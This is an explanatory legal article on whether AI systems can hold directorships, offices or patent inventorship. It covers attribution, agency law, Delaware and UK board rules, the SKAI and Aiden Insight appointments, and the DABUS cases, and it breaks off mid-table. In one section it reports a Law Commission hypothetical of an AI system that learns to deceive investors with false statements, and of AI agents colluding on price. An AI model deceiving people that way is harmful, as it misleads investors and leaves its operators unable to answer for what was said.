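# Legal bars on AI systems holding offices, directorships or formal authority

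## Legal persons, offices and control

Most legal systems reserve certain positions for humans, or for humans and legally recognised organisations. These positions include company director, judge, government minister, licensed doctor and patent inventor, and AI systems generally do not qualify for them. People have still put AI systems forward as inventors, board members and candidates for public office. Lawyers disagree about whether the bars limit what AI systems control or only whose name goes on the document. That argument depends on how ordinary law defines a person and an office, how organisations make decisions, and when one party's act binds another.

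### Persons and offices

A *natural person* is a human being. A *legal person* is anything that can hold rights and owe duties in law, including every human being as well as companies and states. *Legal personhood* is the status of being a legal person. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the public body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, describes this status as a bundle of rights and obligations, commonly including the ability to own property, make contracts, and bring and answer lawsuits in one's own name. The bundle varies between legal persons; a company, for example, can own a factory but cannot marry.

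Legal personhood does not require a mind. India has extended a form of it to temples and New Zealand to a river, so a legislature would face no logical obstacle to giving it to software. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked whether autonomous robots needed a separate legal category. A group of experts replied in an open letter that legal personality for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate, and the idea went no further. That October, Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia, and the same year Tokyo's Shibuya district gave "residency" to an AI system. Some commentators attributed both gestures to publicity.

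For now, AI systems have no legal personhood, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from this premise in its July 2026 statement on harm caused by AI. Somebody else must therefore be responsible for the harm, and the taskforce concluded that existing English law is generally enough to determine who.

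An *office* is a position to which the law attaches powers and duties, whoever holds it. A finance minister's power to sign tax orders, for example, belongs to the post and passes to the successor at handover. The rules on what an office-holder may do are therefore separate from the rules on who may hold the office, and the bars on AI systems mostly concern eligibility. Some offices are open only to natural persons, but others are also open to companies and other legal persons. In some countries, for example, one company may sit on the board of another.

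### How a decision becomes the company's own

A company cannot sign a letter or change its mind. Human beings do these things, and rules of *attribution* determine whether the law treats their acts as the company's. Worthington observed in the lecture *Agents Behaving Badly* (2015) that any modern discussion of attribution begins with Lord Hoffmann's judgment in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), decided by the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand.

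Meridian was a Hong Kong investment manager. Its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager, Ng, had authority to buy and sell Asian shares. In 1990 they abused that authority to help a group of people take over Euro-National, a cash-rich New Zealand company, using money under Meridian's management to finance the purchase of 49 per cent of its shares for NZ$18.2 million. This briefly made Meridian a substantial holder of Euro-National's shares, and New Zealand law required any such holder to give notice once it knew of its position. Meridian gave no notice, and its board and managing director did not know about the shares. The legal question was whether Meridian itself had known.

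Lord Hoffmann set out three kinds of rules for deciding whose acts and knowledge count as a company's. The primary rules come from the company's constitution and general company law, under which, for instance, a resolution of the board counts as the company's decision. Next, under the ordinary law of agency, an employee's trades count as the company's if the board, or someone to whom it has delegated the power, authorised the employee to trade. These rules are usually enough. But some statutes depend on knowledge or another state of mind, and applying the usual rules to them might defeat their purpose. A court then has to devise a special rule by asking whose knowledge is meant to count under the particular statute. For a duty to disclose large shareholdings, the court held that it was the knowledge of the person who had acquired the shares with the company's authority. Koo's knowledge therefore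 counted as Meridian's, and Meridian had broken the law.

The New Zealand Court of Appeal had reached the same result by calling Koo the company's "directing mind and will". The Privy Council held that he did not have to fit this description. Lord Hoffmann wrote in *Meridian* that "There is in fact no such thing as the company as such", only rules that treat certain people's acts as the company's. Most judges and commentators have adopted this approach, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2021), but critics object that companies cannot predict the outcome of a test that changes with each statute. In a later case, Lord Sumption preferred rules that work in much the same way whatever the context.

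The important detail for AI is that every attribution rule in *Meridian* starts with the act, knowledge or intention of a natural person, which is then treated as the company's.

### Why software is not an agent in law

Engineers call a program an *AI agent* when it takes actions towards a goal without routine human direction. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of the common law that US courts often consult, defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is *fiduciary*, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty and care. An estate agent selling a house is a familiar example.

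Agency law requires principals and agents to be persons, and software is not one. The Restatement's comment on computer programs treats them as instrumentalities of the people who use them, and so as neither principals nor agents. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by the law professor Deborah DeMott, explains that a program cannot itself hold legal rights or be subject to obligations. Under agency law it resembles a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Intelligence has little bearing on who can be an agent. A child can be one, and can even bind an adult to a contract that the child could not make alone. A ship cannot appoint a lawyer, although claimants can in some circumstances hold it liable under maritime law.

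In one respect, this low status leaves the operator worse off. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee's "frolic", a wrong committed outside the job. DeMott points out that the user of a program has no such escape. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences in agency law are the same as for a faulty fax machine.

Treating an AI system as a tool also disadvantages its operator, because a tool owes nobody a duty of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares the meanings of "agent" in computer science and law. It finds that computer scientists and lawyers both worry about vague instructions, but that computer scientists have done much less work on loyalty and on the third parties an agent deals with. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, including discretion and unequal information,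 and argues that the traditional remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

A US appeals court has applied the tool view to an AI agent. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser whose Assistant can shop on Amazon when a user asks it to. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and won an early injunction. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's machine to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. It reasoned that the user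 had accessed Amazon's computers and that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling is narrow because it concerns only computer-access statutes at a preliminary stage, and the judges acknowledged that the answer might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose maker's servers contacted Amazon directly. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's account, thinks a software provider could at some point become the legally relevant actor, but that nobody can yet tell where that point is.

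### Contracts that software makes

A program can legally bind its operator without being anyone's legal agent. In the United States the main authority is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start or respond to an action without review by an individual. The term is misleading, because the Act's definition of "person" excludes such programs.

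Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Massachusetts, for example, has enacted word for word, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. This settles an old worry that machines cannot make contracts because they have no intentions and so cannot agree to anything. The commissioners explain in their official comment that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". In their example, a car manufacturer's computer orders parts when preset conditions are met, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges shipment. The companies have a contract even though nobody on either staff has seen the order. Section 9 attributes the order to the manufacturer, just as if an employee had typed it.

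A person who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, can cancel the deal if the program offered no chance to correct the error and the person promptly reports it, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. An operator whose program makes a mistake gets no such relief and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 was written for programs that work within fixed instructions. Its drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's AI shopping agents can probably bind the people who use them.

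### Three kinds of bar

The rules that keep AI systems out of positions take three forms, and they differ in what it would take to remove them.

The plainest legal bar is a statute that requires the holder of a post to be a natural person, as Delaware's corporation law does for directors. Such a rule excludes companies as well as software. It would still exclude AI systems if they were made legal persons, because a legal person need not be a natural one. Opening the post to them would require amending the rule itself.

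Other bars depend on a single word that courts read as meaning a human, such as "inventor" or "author". How much a word excludes depends on the word and the statute. The Perplexity case depended partly on "whoever", which the judges interpreted using a dictionary and a definition elsewhere in the federal criminal code that covers individuals, corporations and other associations. "Whoever" therefore includes companies but not programs. These bars are the easiest to change, because a later court could read the word differently, and a legislature that made AI systems legal persons might change the word's meaning without amending the statute that contains it.

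An exclusion law, such as those passed by several US states, declares that AI systems are not legal persons and may not be recognised as such. It need not mention any post, but it removes the status on which a claim to a post might rest and stops courts from stretching the meaning of a word to include AI. It does not by itself stop anyone from using AI as a tool.

### Formal authority and actual control

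*Formal authority* is the power to make decisions that the law recognises as an institution's own. Titles matter here because outsiders rely on them for some idea of what the holder may do. DeMott describes a Massachusetts case in which a man used an email address at a company where he held no position to arrange a purchase of scrap railcars, then paid with a cheque that bounced. The seller sued the company and lost. The court reasoned that an email address alone does not show that its user may buy railcars, since otherwise every employee, down to the night watchman, could bind the firm.

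*Actual control* is the ability to determine what an institution does, with or without formal authority. For example, a company with one human director might own a garden shop and subscribe to an AI pricing system. Every night the system checks the stock, the weather forecast and rival shops' prices, then sends a new price to each electronic shelf label. The staff do not touch the labels, and the director has not looked at the settings since spring. The system sets every price in the shop, though it holds no post and is nobody's agent in law. The director keeps all the formal authority and could cancel the subscription at any time, and each sale is the company's contract. Bars on AI systems holding office do not apply to this arrangement, because a human holds the only office.

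English law already allows for someone controlling a company without holding office in it. The Law Commission notes that a limited company must disclose both its directors and its "people with significant control". The pricing system would not be listed as either, since it is not a person.

Attribution works well enough for deciding who owes a customer a refund, but less well when liability depends on what somebody knew. The Law Commission imagines two competitors' AI agents colluding on price without either business knowing, and then works through a harder case. A company lets an AI system write to investors unsupervised, and the system learns that false statements persuade more of them. The Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly. The system cannot commit a crime, and the company can generally be guilty only through the acts and state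 of mind of a natural person. In *Meridian*, Koo knew what he had bought. In the Law Commission's example no employee has read the messages, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and took it unreasonably. If that failed, nobody would be criminally liable, although the investors had been deceived.

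## Company directors and officers

A company's directors meet as a board, which manages the company or supervises the people who do. Shareholders usually elect the directors and can usually remove them. Officers, such as the chief executive and the treasurer, run the business day to day under the board. An AI system that became a director would vote on the board's decisions, so company law has the clearest bars and has seen the most publicised attempts to get round them.

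### Who may sit on a board

Many large US corporations are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A corporation's founding certificate or its bylaws (its internal rules) may add qualifications, such as owning shares, but the section does not let them remove the natural-person requirement.

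British law is looser, requiring only that a company have "at least one director who is a natural person" (section 155 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006*). Once a company meets that requirement, "any legal person" can be a director, including another company or a firm, according to the government's explanatory notes to the Act. A public company, which needs at least two directors, could therefore have one human and one company on its board. Before the 2006 Act, British law did not restrict corporate directors, according to a 2017 post on Oxford Law Blogs.

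Parliament voted in 2015 to tighten the rule. Section 156A would require every director to be a natural person. Any other appointment would be void, and the company and its officers in default would commit an offence. Ministers could allow exceptions by regulation, provided that each company kept at least one human director. But the section has been in force since March 2024 only "for specified purposes", so companies can still serve as directors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the timing of the restriction is unclear. A compliance guide on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, expects an exception for UK corporate entities whose own directors are all humans with verified identities.

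No AI system can be a director under either country's rules today. Legal personhood would change that only in Britain, where an AI system could then serve as a director alongside a single human, unless section 156A had come fully into force.

Indian law, like Delaware's, limits boards to individuals. Jain (2026), in *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, explains that this limit is in section 149(1) of the Companies Act 2013 and that the surrounding rules also assume directors are human. For example, at least one director must have lived in India for 182 days, and each needs an identification number obtained through a check linked to Aadhaar, the national identity system.

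### Officers

Delaware's rule on officers, Section 142, has no equivalent limit and does not use the words "natural person". It lets a corporation have whatever officers, titles and duties its bylaws or board provide for. One officer must record the proceedings of meetings, and the company needs enough officers to sign its legal documents and stock certificates.

Software is still ineligible. The section refers to "the same person" holding several offices, so the obstacle is the lack of legal personhood, as it is for the second seat on a British board. A company may call its pricing system "chief pricing officer", but the title gives the system no legal office. The company can also leave a post unfilled, since under section 142(d) a failure to elect officers does not affect the corporation's existence.

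### Electing an AI system to a board of three

Suppose a Delaware corporation has three directors, Ortiz, Lund and Hale. At the annual meeting, the stockholders elect an AI system to replace Hale.

The election does not make the system a director, because section 141(b) bars it from being one. The election might not remove Hale either. Under the same section, a director stays in office until a successor is "elected and qualified", or until an earlier resignation or removal. The system can never qualify, so on the natural reading Hale is still a director, though he may not know it. The rest of the example assumes that Hale has resigned, which leaves the third seat empty.

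A board can act at a meeting only if it has a *quorum*, the minimum number of directors who must attend. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all board seats, including vacant ones. *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, concerned a shell company whose directors had resigned until only George Farley remained on a three-seat board. He asked at least six people to join him, and all declined. In February 2016 he signed documents as the sole director that issued millions of shares to himself, and he also awarded himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Laster held that he could do neither, because one director out of three was not a quorum and Farley could not avoid the requirement by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting.

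Ortiz and Lund must therefore both attend. The AI system's attendance does not count, however actively it takes part. A resolution needs the votes of a majority of the directors present, and a majority of two is two, so Ortiz and Lund must also agree.

| What happens at the meeting | What the minutes record | What counts in law |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz and Lund vote yes, the AI system votes no | Passed, 2 to 1 | Passed, 2 to 0 |
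| Ortiz and the AI system vote yes, Lund votes no | Passed, 2 to 1 | Failed, 1 to 1 |
| Ortiz and Lund vote no, the AI system votes yes | Failed, 1 to 2 | Failed, 0 to 2 |
| Only Ortiz and the AI system attend, and both vote yes | Passed, 2 to 0 | No quorum, so no valid decision |

The system's vote can never lawfully change a result on this board, but the company may mistakenly believe that it has. If Ortiz and the system "approve" a new issue of shares over Lund's objection, investors may pay for stock that the board never authorised. Bylaws can lower the quorum to as little as one third of the board. Ortiz could then act alone, but that power would come from the bylaws, and the system's vote would still have no legal effect.

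Section 205 of Delaware's corporation law lets the Court of Chancery validate a defective corporate act. Applied Energetics argued that the court could not validate Farley's acts, because a company with one director out of three had no power to issue shares. Laster disagreed, reasoning that the company had that power, as any corporation does, but that the right people had not properly authorised the issue. A court can supply the missing authorisation afterwards but does not have to, and Laster left open whether Farley deserved it. Shares issued on an AI system's casting vote would have the same defect, so the company could ask a court to validate them.

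Section 161 of the British Companies Act is broader and needs no application to a court. It makes the acts of "a person acting as a director" valid even if someone later discovers a defect in the appointment. It fits AI systems poorly, because an AI system is not a person and people would already know that it was not human when they appointed it.

### What a board may hand over

Directors of a large company do not make most of its decisions. Section 141(a) of the Delaware statute allows for this by requiring that the business be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. A board can have staff set prices and hire people, and the staff can use software to do it. The section does not require a human to look at each order or price. Under the rules on electronic agents, the company remains bound by what its systems do.

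Other parts of the statute limit how far this can go. A board may give a committee nearly all its powers, but every member must be a director, which keeps AI systems off it. In corporations formed since July 1996, even such a committee may not change the bylaws or approve a matter that the statute sends to the stockholders, as it does most mergers. Since a committee of directors cannot make these decisions, a board can hardly leave them to a program. The founding certificate can move powers away from the board, but only to a "person or persons", which, as worded, could include a company but not an AI system.

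Most decisions fall well inside these limits, and for them the question is whether the board is still directing the business. A lender's board might let an AI system approve loans of up to $50,000. If the directors chose the lending policy, read the default figures every quarter and can switch the system off, they are directing the business even though they see none of the loans. If they instead resolve to buy every company the system recommends and to stop discussing acquisitions, they have given up a judgment that the law expects them to make, which lawyers call *abdication*. A board that reads and discusses each recommendation, but has agreed every time for three years, falls between these two cases. Its minutes would look the same whether the directors were persuaded or had stopped thinking, and section 141 provides no test for telling which.

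Delaware law lets directors leave the timing of a decision to a machine. Under section 141(f), a board can act without a meeting if all its members consent, and a director can sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, when a stated event happens. The statute does not limit the kind of event, so a board could apparently consent to building a warehouse once a forecasting system's estimate of demand passes a set figure. Each director could withdraw their consent at any time before it takes effect.

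Kazakhstan's company law is stricter on delegation. Article 53 of *On joint stock companies* reserves certain matters for the board, including pricing new shares and appointing the chief executive, and forbids the board to delegate them to management. Article 54 bars directors from transferring their functions to anyone else.

### Relying on what software reports

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, a director is "fully protected" in relying in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees or board committees. The protection also covers reliance on reports from anyone else, if the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care. For example, a board that buys a factory on a reputable engineer's advice is protected even if the engineer was wrong.

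An AI system is not an officer, an employee, a committee or a person. A director who follows a chatbot's advice on whether to buy a factory therefore does not get the protection given to directors who rely on experts, however good the system is. Giving the system the title of officer would not change this, because the title does not make it an officer in law.

AI output can still reach the board through sources that the section covers. If the finance director uses an AI system to prepare a forecast, checks it and presents it, the other directors are relying on an officer's report. A consulting firm that sells AI analysis is a legal person, so its report may qualify if the firm is competent in the subject and the company chose it carefully. Protection is least certain for the company's own records, which AI systems may increasingly write. The section protects reliance on "records of the corporation"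 without mentioning who or what produced them, so a director could argue that figures generated by software count. The director would still need to act in good faith, and would struggle to show this if there was reason to think the figures were invented.

A director who loses this protection must defend the decision on its merits, and can still avoid liability by showing enough care in the circumstances. One who tested the system against past results, compared its answer with a human expert's and asked about its known errors would have considerable evidence of that care.

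According to Jain, a rule made by the Securities and Exchange Board of India holds the businesses the Board regulates "solely responsible" for the output of any AI tool they deploy, whether they built it or bought it, and they cannot pass that responsibility to the supplier.

### Vital and Aiden Insight

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board. Its managing partner said the firm would not invest without Vital's approval, as Jain recounts. This gave Vital real influence, but that influence did not depend on a directorship. Partners in any firm can agree to invest only after a clean credit check, and that does not make the credit check a director. Vital was software without legal personhood, so it could not owe a director's duties or be held liable for breaching them, whatever its title. The humans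 who had agreed to follow its decisions held the veto and could have ended the arrangement at their next meeting.

International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, avoided the question of whether an AI system can legally be a director. In February 2024 it gave an AI system called Aiden Insight a new position on its board, which the Abu Dhabi Media Office described as "non-voting board observer". An observer attends meetings and may speak, but is not a director. Fortune (2024) reported that Aiden's work would include risk assessment and compliance monitoring. At its first meeting, on 6 May 2024, it analysed decades of business data and market trends, according to a release from IHC (2024). A second version, still an observer, attended the board meeting on the first-quarter results for 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone*.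 A Delaware company could do the same, since nothing in section 141 stops a board from having software at its meetings.

### SKAI at Samruk-Kazyna

Kazakhstan went further and announced an AI system with a vote. On 26 September 2025 the government elected SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund is a joint stock company that holds the state's stakes in oil, railways, energy and other industries. The government is its only shareholder and the prime minister chairs its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), published a week later, introduced SKAI as a digital independent director "with voting rights". SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, runs on a supercomputer inside the country, and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. The Prime Minister's office repeated the claim about voting rights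 when SKAI joined its first meeting, which reviewed the fund's results for nine months of the year.

The fund's claim conflicts with the wording of article 54 of Kazakhstan's joint stock company law, which provides that "An individual only may be a member of the board of directors." When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund cited article 8 of its own statute, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis from a Kazakh law firm, finds this answer weak. Article 8 specifies who elects the directors but not who is eligible, and under the fund's statute the joint stock company law still applies unless the statute provides otherwise. Ospanov adds that if the power to elect members overrode the rule on individuals, the government could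 presumably elect a company as a director too, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow.

The fund's later publications weaken its position further. Its sustainability page, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, states that the criteria for choosing directors follow the joint stock company law, which restricts boards to individuals. According to the same page, the board has eight directors, four of them independent. SKAI is not one of the four, although the fund told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange in 2025 that it was electing SKAI as an independent director. In 2026 a railway company that the fund owns prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong. The part of its draft prospectus that appears as HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", which is more cautious than the fund's description at the launch. The fund has nonetheless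 not withdrawn SKAI's membership. A May 2026 notice from the exchange, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), gives the size of the board as eight, which is correct only if SKAI is included.

The fund's attendance figures partly show whether SKAI's vote has mattered. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, from the annual report for 2025, reports that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. Five human directors took part in every meeting that year. The law requires at least half of the board for a quorum, which was at most four people, so the board had that minimum without SKAI each time. Decisions need a simple majority of those taking part, so SKAI's vote could have changed one only if the humans were almost evenly divided.

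Absentee votes, in which directors return ballots instead of meeting, are a harder problem. A decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot, since the law forbids directors to hand their functions to others and software cannot sign for itself. The board held only five in-person meetings in 2025 and SKAI took part in six meetings, so at least one of the six must have been an absentee vote. A person presumably had to submit SKAI's ballot or enter its position in the record.

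Few people could take any of this to court. Article 58 lets a director challenge an irregular decision if they missed the meeting or voted against it, and lets a shareholder challenge one that harms the company's rights or their own. The government that elected SKAI is the fund's only shareholder, and the directors owe their seats to it. Investors in the fund's bonds and subsidiaries have more reason to worry, though they have less standing to sue. Ospanov advises anyone entering a deal with the group to ask for a written promise of compensation if a decision SKAI took part in turns out to be invalid.

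### Whether a director needs a mind

Lawmakers could change all these rules, but Jain argues that they have good reason to keep them, because a director's duties make sense only for something with a mind. Indian directors must act in good faith, which requires actual honesty, and must exercise independent judgment. They must also avoid conflicts between their own interests and the company's. Jain writes that a system with no interests of its own cannot be tempted by them, and that any bias in its output comes from whoever built or trained it. The problem is greater in criminal law, where some offences carry prison sentences. Indian courts find a company guilty by looking for a guilty state of mind in the people who direct it, so if the responsible director were an AI system, there would be nobody to convict.

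Jain makes a related point about the *business judgment rule*, under which courts avoid second-guessing honest business decisions that turn out badly. An Indian court applying the rule asks whether a reasonable businessman would have thought the decision was in the company's best interest. A decision-maker without beliefs has no honest belief for the court to protect.

The other half of the objection is that an AI system owns nothing, so it could not compensate the company if it broke a duty. A human director may have to pay, and the prospect of losing their own money encourages care. A court could order the AI system's removal, but the company could install an identical copy the same day.

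Supporters of AI directors can point out that British law has long allowed one company to serve as a director of another, even though a company has no mind of its own. In a 2017 Oxford Law Blogs post, scholars proposed that the United States also allow firms to serve as directors and sell board services to other companies, citing "many advantages over natural persons". Their proposal concerned firms, not AI, but part of their reasoning also applies to AI. A firm can hold capital or insurance against claims, and may be better able to pay than a retired executive. A legislature could similarly require insurance or a deposit before an AI system is appointed. This would address compensation but not deterrence, since the system would not feel the loss.

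The comparison between corporate and AI directors is weaker on state of mind. A corporate director acts through people, and a court can treat their knowledge and intentions as the company's own, as the Privy Council did with Koo's knowledge in Meridian. With an AI director there may be no such person. Supporters could answer that many duties do not depend on state of mind. A court can judge care by comparing a decision with what a competent director would have done, and it can test for disloyalty by checking whether the system kept favouring its maker's products. Logs might make this easier than reconstructing what a human was thinking. This answer works for care and some kinds of disloyalty, but not for fraud or any other offence that depends on knowledge or intent.

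One possible compromise, based on section 155, would let AI systems join a board so long as one director was human. On a board of two AI systems and one human, the AI systems could outvote the human every time, even though the human was the only director a court could send to prison.

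## Inventors in patent law

The objections to AI directors mostly concern duties that software cannot bear, but inventors have few duties. The law gives them the first right to a *patent*, which lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time. A patent applicant must name the inventor, even if the applicant is a company. Patent law therefore raises the question of whether software can hold a right and transfer it.

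Stephen Thaler, an AI developer from Missouri, has asked courts and patent offices in at least ten legal systems to decide whether an AI system can be an inventor. He owns an AI system called DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience). According to *The Return of DABUS* (2025), a post on NIPC Law's intellectual property blog, he credits it with a new kind of food container, a light beacon and a way of attracting attention in an emergency. In October 2018 he began applying for patents on these inventions, naming DABUS as the inventor.

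Stephen Thaler, who named his AI system DABUS as the inventor in patent applications, wrote to the European Patent Office that "machines should not own patents." He argued that a machine's owner should own whatever the machine invents.

### Two steps from inventor to applicant

The European Patent Convention, the treaty that governs the European Patent Office, gives the right to a patent to the inventor or the inventor's "successor in title", meaning someone who has taken over the right. For example, if an engineer at a kettle manufacturer designs a spout that does not drip, she is the inventor, but her employment passes the right to the company, which applies for the patent. An applicant who did not invent the product must therefore identify an inventor whom the law recognises and show how the right passed from that inventor to them.

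Thaler had to show both that DABUS was an inventor and that its rights had passed to him. Even if a court had accepted the first point, he would have failed on the second, because a program that cannot hold rights has none to transfer.

The European Patent Office refused Stephen Thaler's applications naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Its appeal board upheld the refusals in two almost identical decisions, J 8/20 and J 9/20, the second titled *Designation of inventor/DABUS II* (2021). The board held that "inventor" ordinarily means a person. It reasoned that the rules on naming inventors exist mainly to protect inventors' rights, and that a machine cannot have rights because it lacks legal capacity.

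Thaler's fallback argument was that he need not name an inventor if no human had invented the container. The board thought this was arguable. But an applicant who is not the inventor must also state where the right to the patent came from. Thaler first said he was DABUS's employer, and nine days later that he was its successor in title. The office replied that a machine can neither be an employee nor transfer a right. On appeal he relied on having created and owned DABUS, which did not make him anyone's successor. The board acknowledged that some inventions might therefore be patentable even though nobody had a right to the patent, and left lawmakers to decide whether this was a real problem.

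The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler on both points. According to its official press summary, *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023), Thaler stated on his application forms that he was not an inventor. British law defines an inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". The court held that this must be a natural person and that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to apply in its place. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that British law treats an application that names no human inventor as withdrawn.

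The British patent office had not investigated whether DABUS really worked alone. The Supreme Court thought it proper for the office to take Thaler's statements at face value, according to IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023). The judgment also left open whether patents should cover inventions made by autonomous machines. Lord Kitchin, who wrote it, agreed with the patent office that the appeal did not concern that question, as NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) recounts.

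In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that inventors must be human. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in federal statutes means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Act also refers to an individual as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". Thaler had submitted, on behalf of his AI system DABUS, the sworn statement that US law requires from inventors. He had also filed a document assigning himself DABUS's rights as an inventor, but the court did not need to consider whether the assignment worked, because DABUS could not be an inventor.

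Thaler pointed out that other sections of the Act use "whoever", which covers companies. The judges answered that the definition of an inventor does not use that word, and that a company's ability to infringe a patent does not show that a non-human can invent. Earlier cases had already held that neither companies nor states can be inventors. An American law that merely made AI systems legal persons would therefore not make them inventors.

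European law may leave slightly more room for AI inventors. The European Patent Office's boards require an inventor to be a person "with legal capacity", but do not always add that the person must be human. Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026), a blog post on a later DABUS decision, suggests that this wording might matter if a country gave AI agents some legal capacity. The opening is narrow, because the office's rules also require the inventor's family name, given names and place of residence.

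The only court judgment in favour of DABUS came from Australia. On 30 July 2021 the Federal Court accepted that an AI system could be an inventor, but an appeal bench of the same court reversed the decision in April 2022. Thaler's attempt to take the case to the High Court failed that November. Courts in Taiwan, New Zealand and South Korea have also ruled against him, as did Japan's Intellectual Property High Court in January 2025.

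South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor, and he cited it in the American case. The Federal Circuit gave it no weight because the South African office had not been interpreting American law. The grant is also weak evidence about South African law, because the office checks the formalities of applications, not their substance, and granted the patent without any argument about whether a machine can invent.

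### Thaler names himself

In *DABUS* (2024), Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, considered four versions of Thaler's patent application. The first named DABUS as the inventor, "c/o Stephen L. Thaler". The second named no inventor. The third named Thaler but added a sentence to the description of the invention saying that an AI called DABUS had created it. The court refused these three and accepted the fourth, which named Thaler as the person who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

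The third version could mean either that Thaler had used DABUS as a tool or that he was not really the inventor. The fourth presented Thaler as the inventor and DABUS as the means. The court considered the mention of AI legally irrelevant and therefore harmless.

The German judges also explained that a person can be the inventor of something an AI system found. The person's contribution must have significantly influenced the overall success, but need not be inventive in itself. An applicant who believes that the AI made the main contribution can still name a human. The court did not decide whether owning the system is enough, or whether the person must have trained it, set its task or chosen among its results. It reasoned that some human contribution would always exist because, according to current science, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence.

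Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) went further in *Patentanmeldung CH000408/2021 Lebensmittelbehälter* (2025) and decided that Thaler's own contribution was enough for him to be named as the inventor. It refused to register DABUS as the inventor or to let the application proceed with no inventor, but ordered the Swiss patent office to continue examining the application with Thaler as the inventor. The patent office had doubted that DABUS could have produced the invention without human input. The court found no need to resolve this, because Thaler had helped to supply the data and train the system, and had then recognised its output as an invention and passed it to his patent lawyers.

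The Swiss court would not have accepted owning or paying for an AI system as enough to make someone an inventor, since financing research does not make an investor one. It was more sympathetic to the view, which it said most scholars hold, that the inventor is whoever recognises an AI system's output as a patentable invention. Patent law already protects accidental discoveries, so the result matters, however someone reached it. The judges added that human contributions become harder to identify as AI systems become more autonomous. Thaler had asked for this outcome only as his third choice, and the court ordered him to pay five-sixths of the costs.

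Similar attempts failed in Britain and at the European Patent Office. Two days after the UK Supreme Court's judgment, Thaler filed a new UK form naming himself as inventor. He added that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria", as Mishcon de Reya recounts. In September 2025 the High Court found the form "obviously defective". According to The IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), it held that he could not claim inventions he had previously credited to DABUS.

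Thaler tried five versions of the inventor designation at the European Patent Office. An appeal board considered them in *Designation of inventor/DABUS*, decided on 5 February 2026. This table compares the versions that named him.

| Where and when | What the application stated | Result |
|---|---|---|
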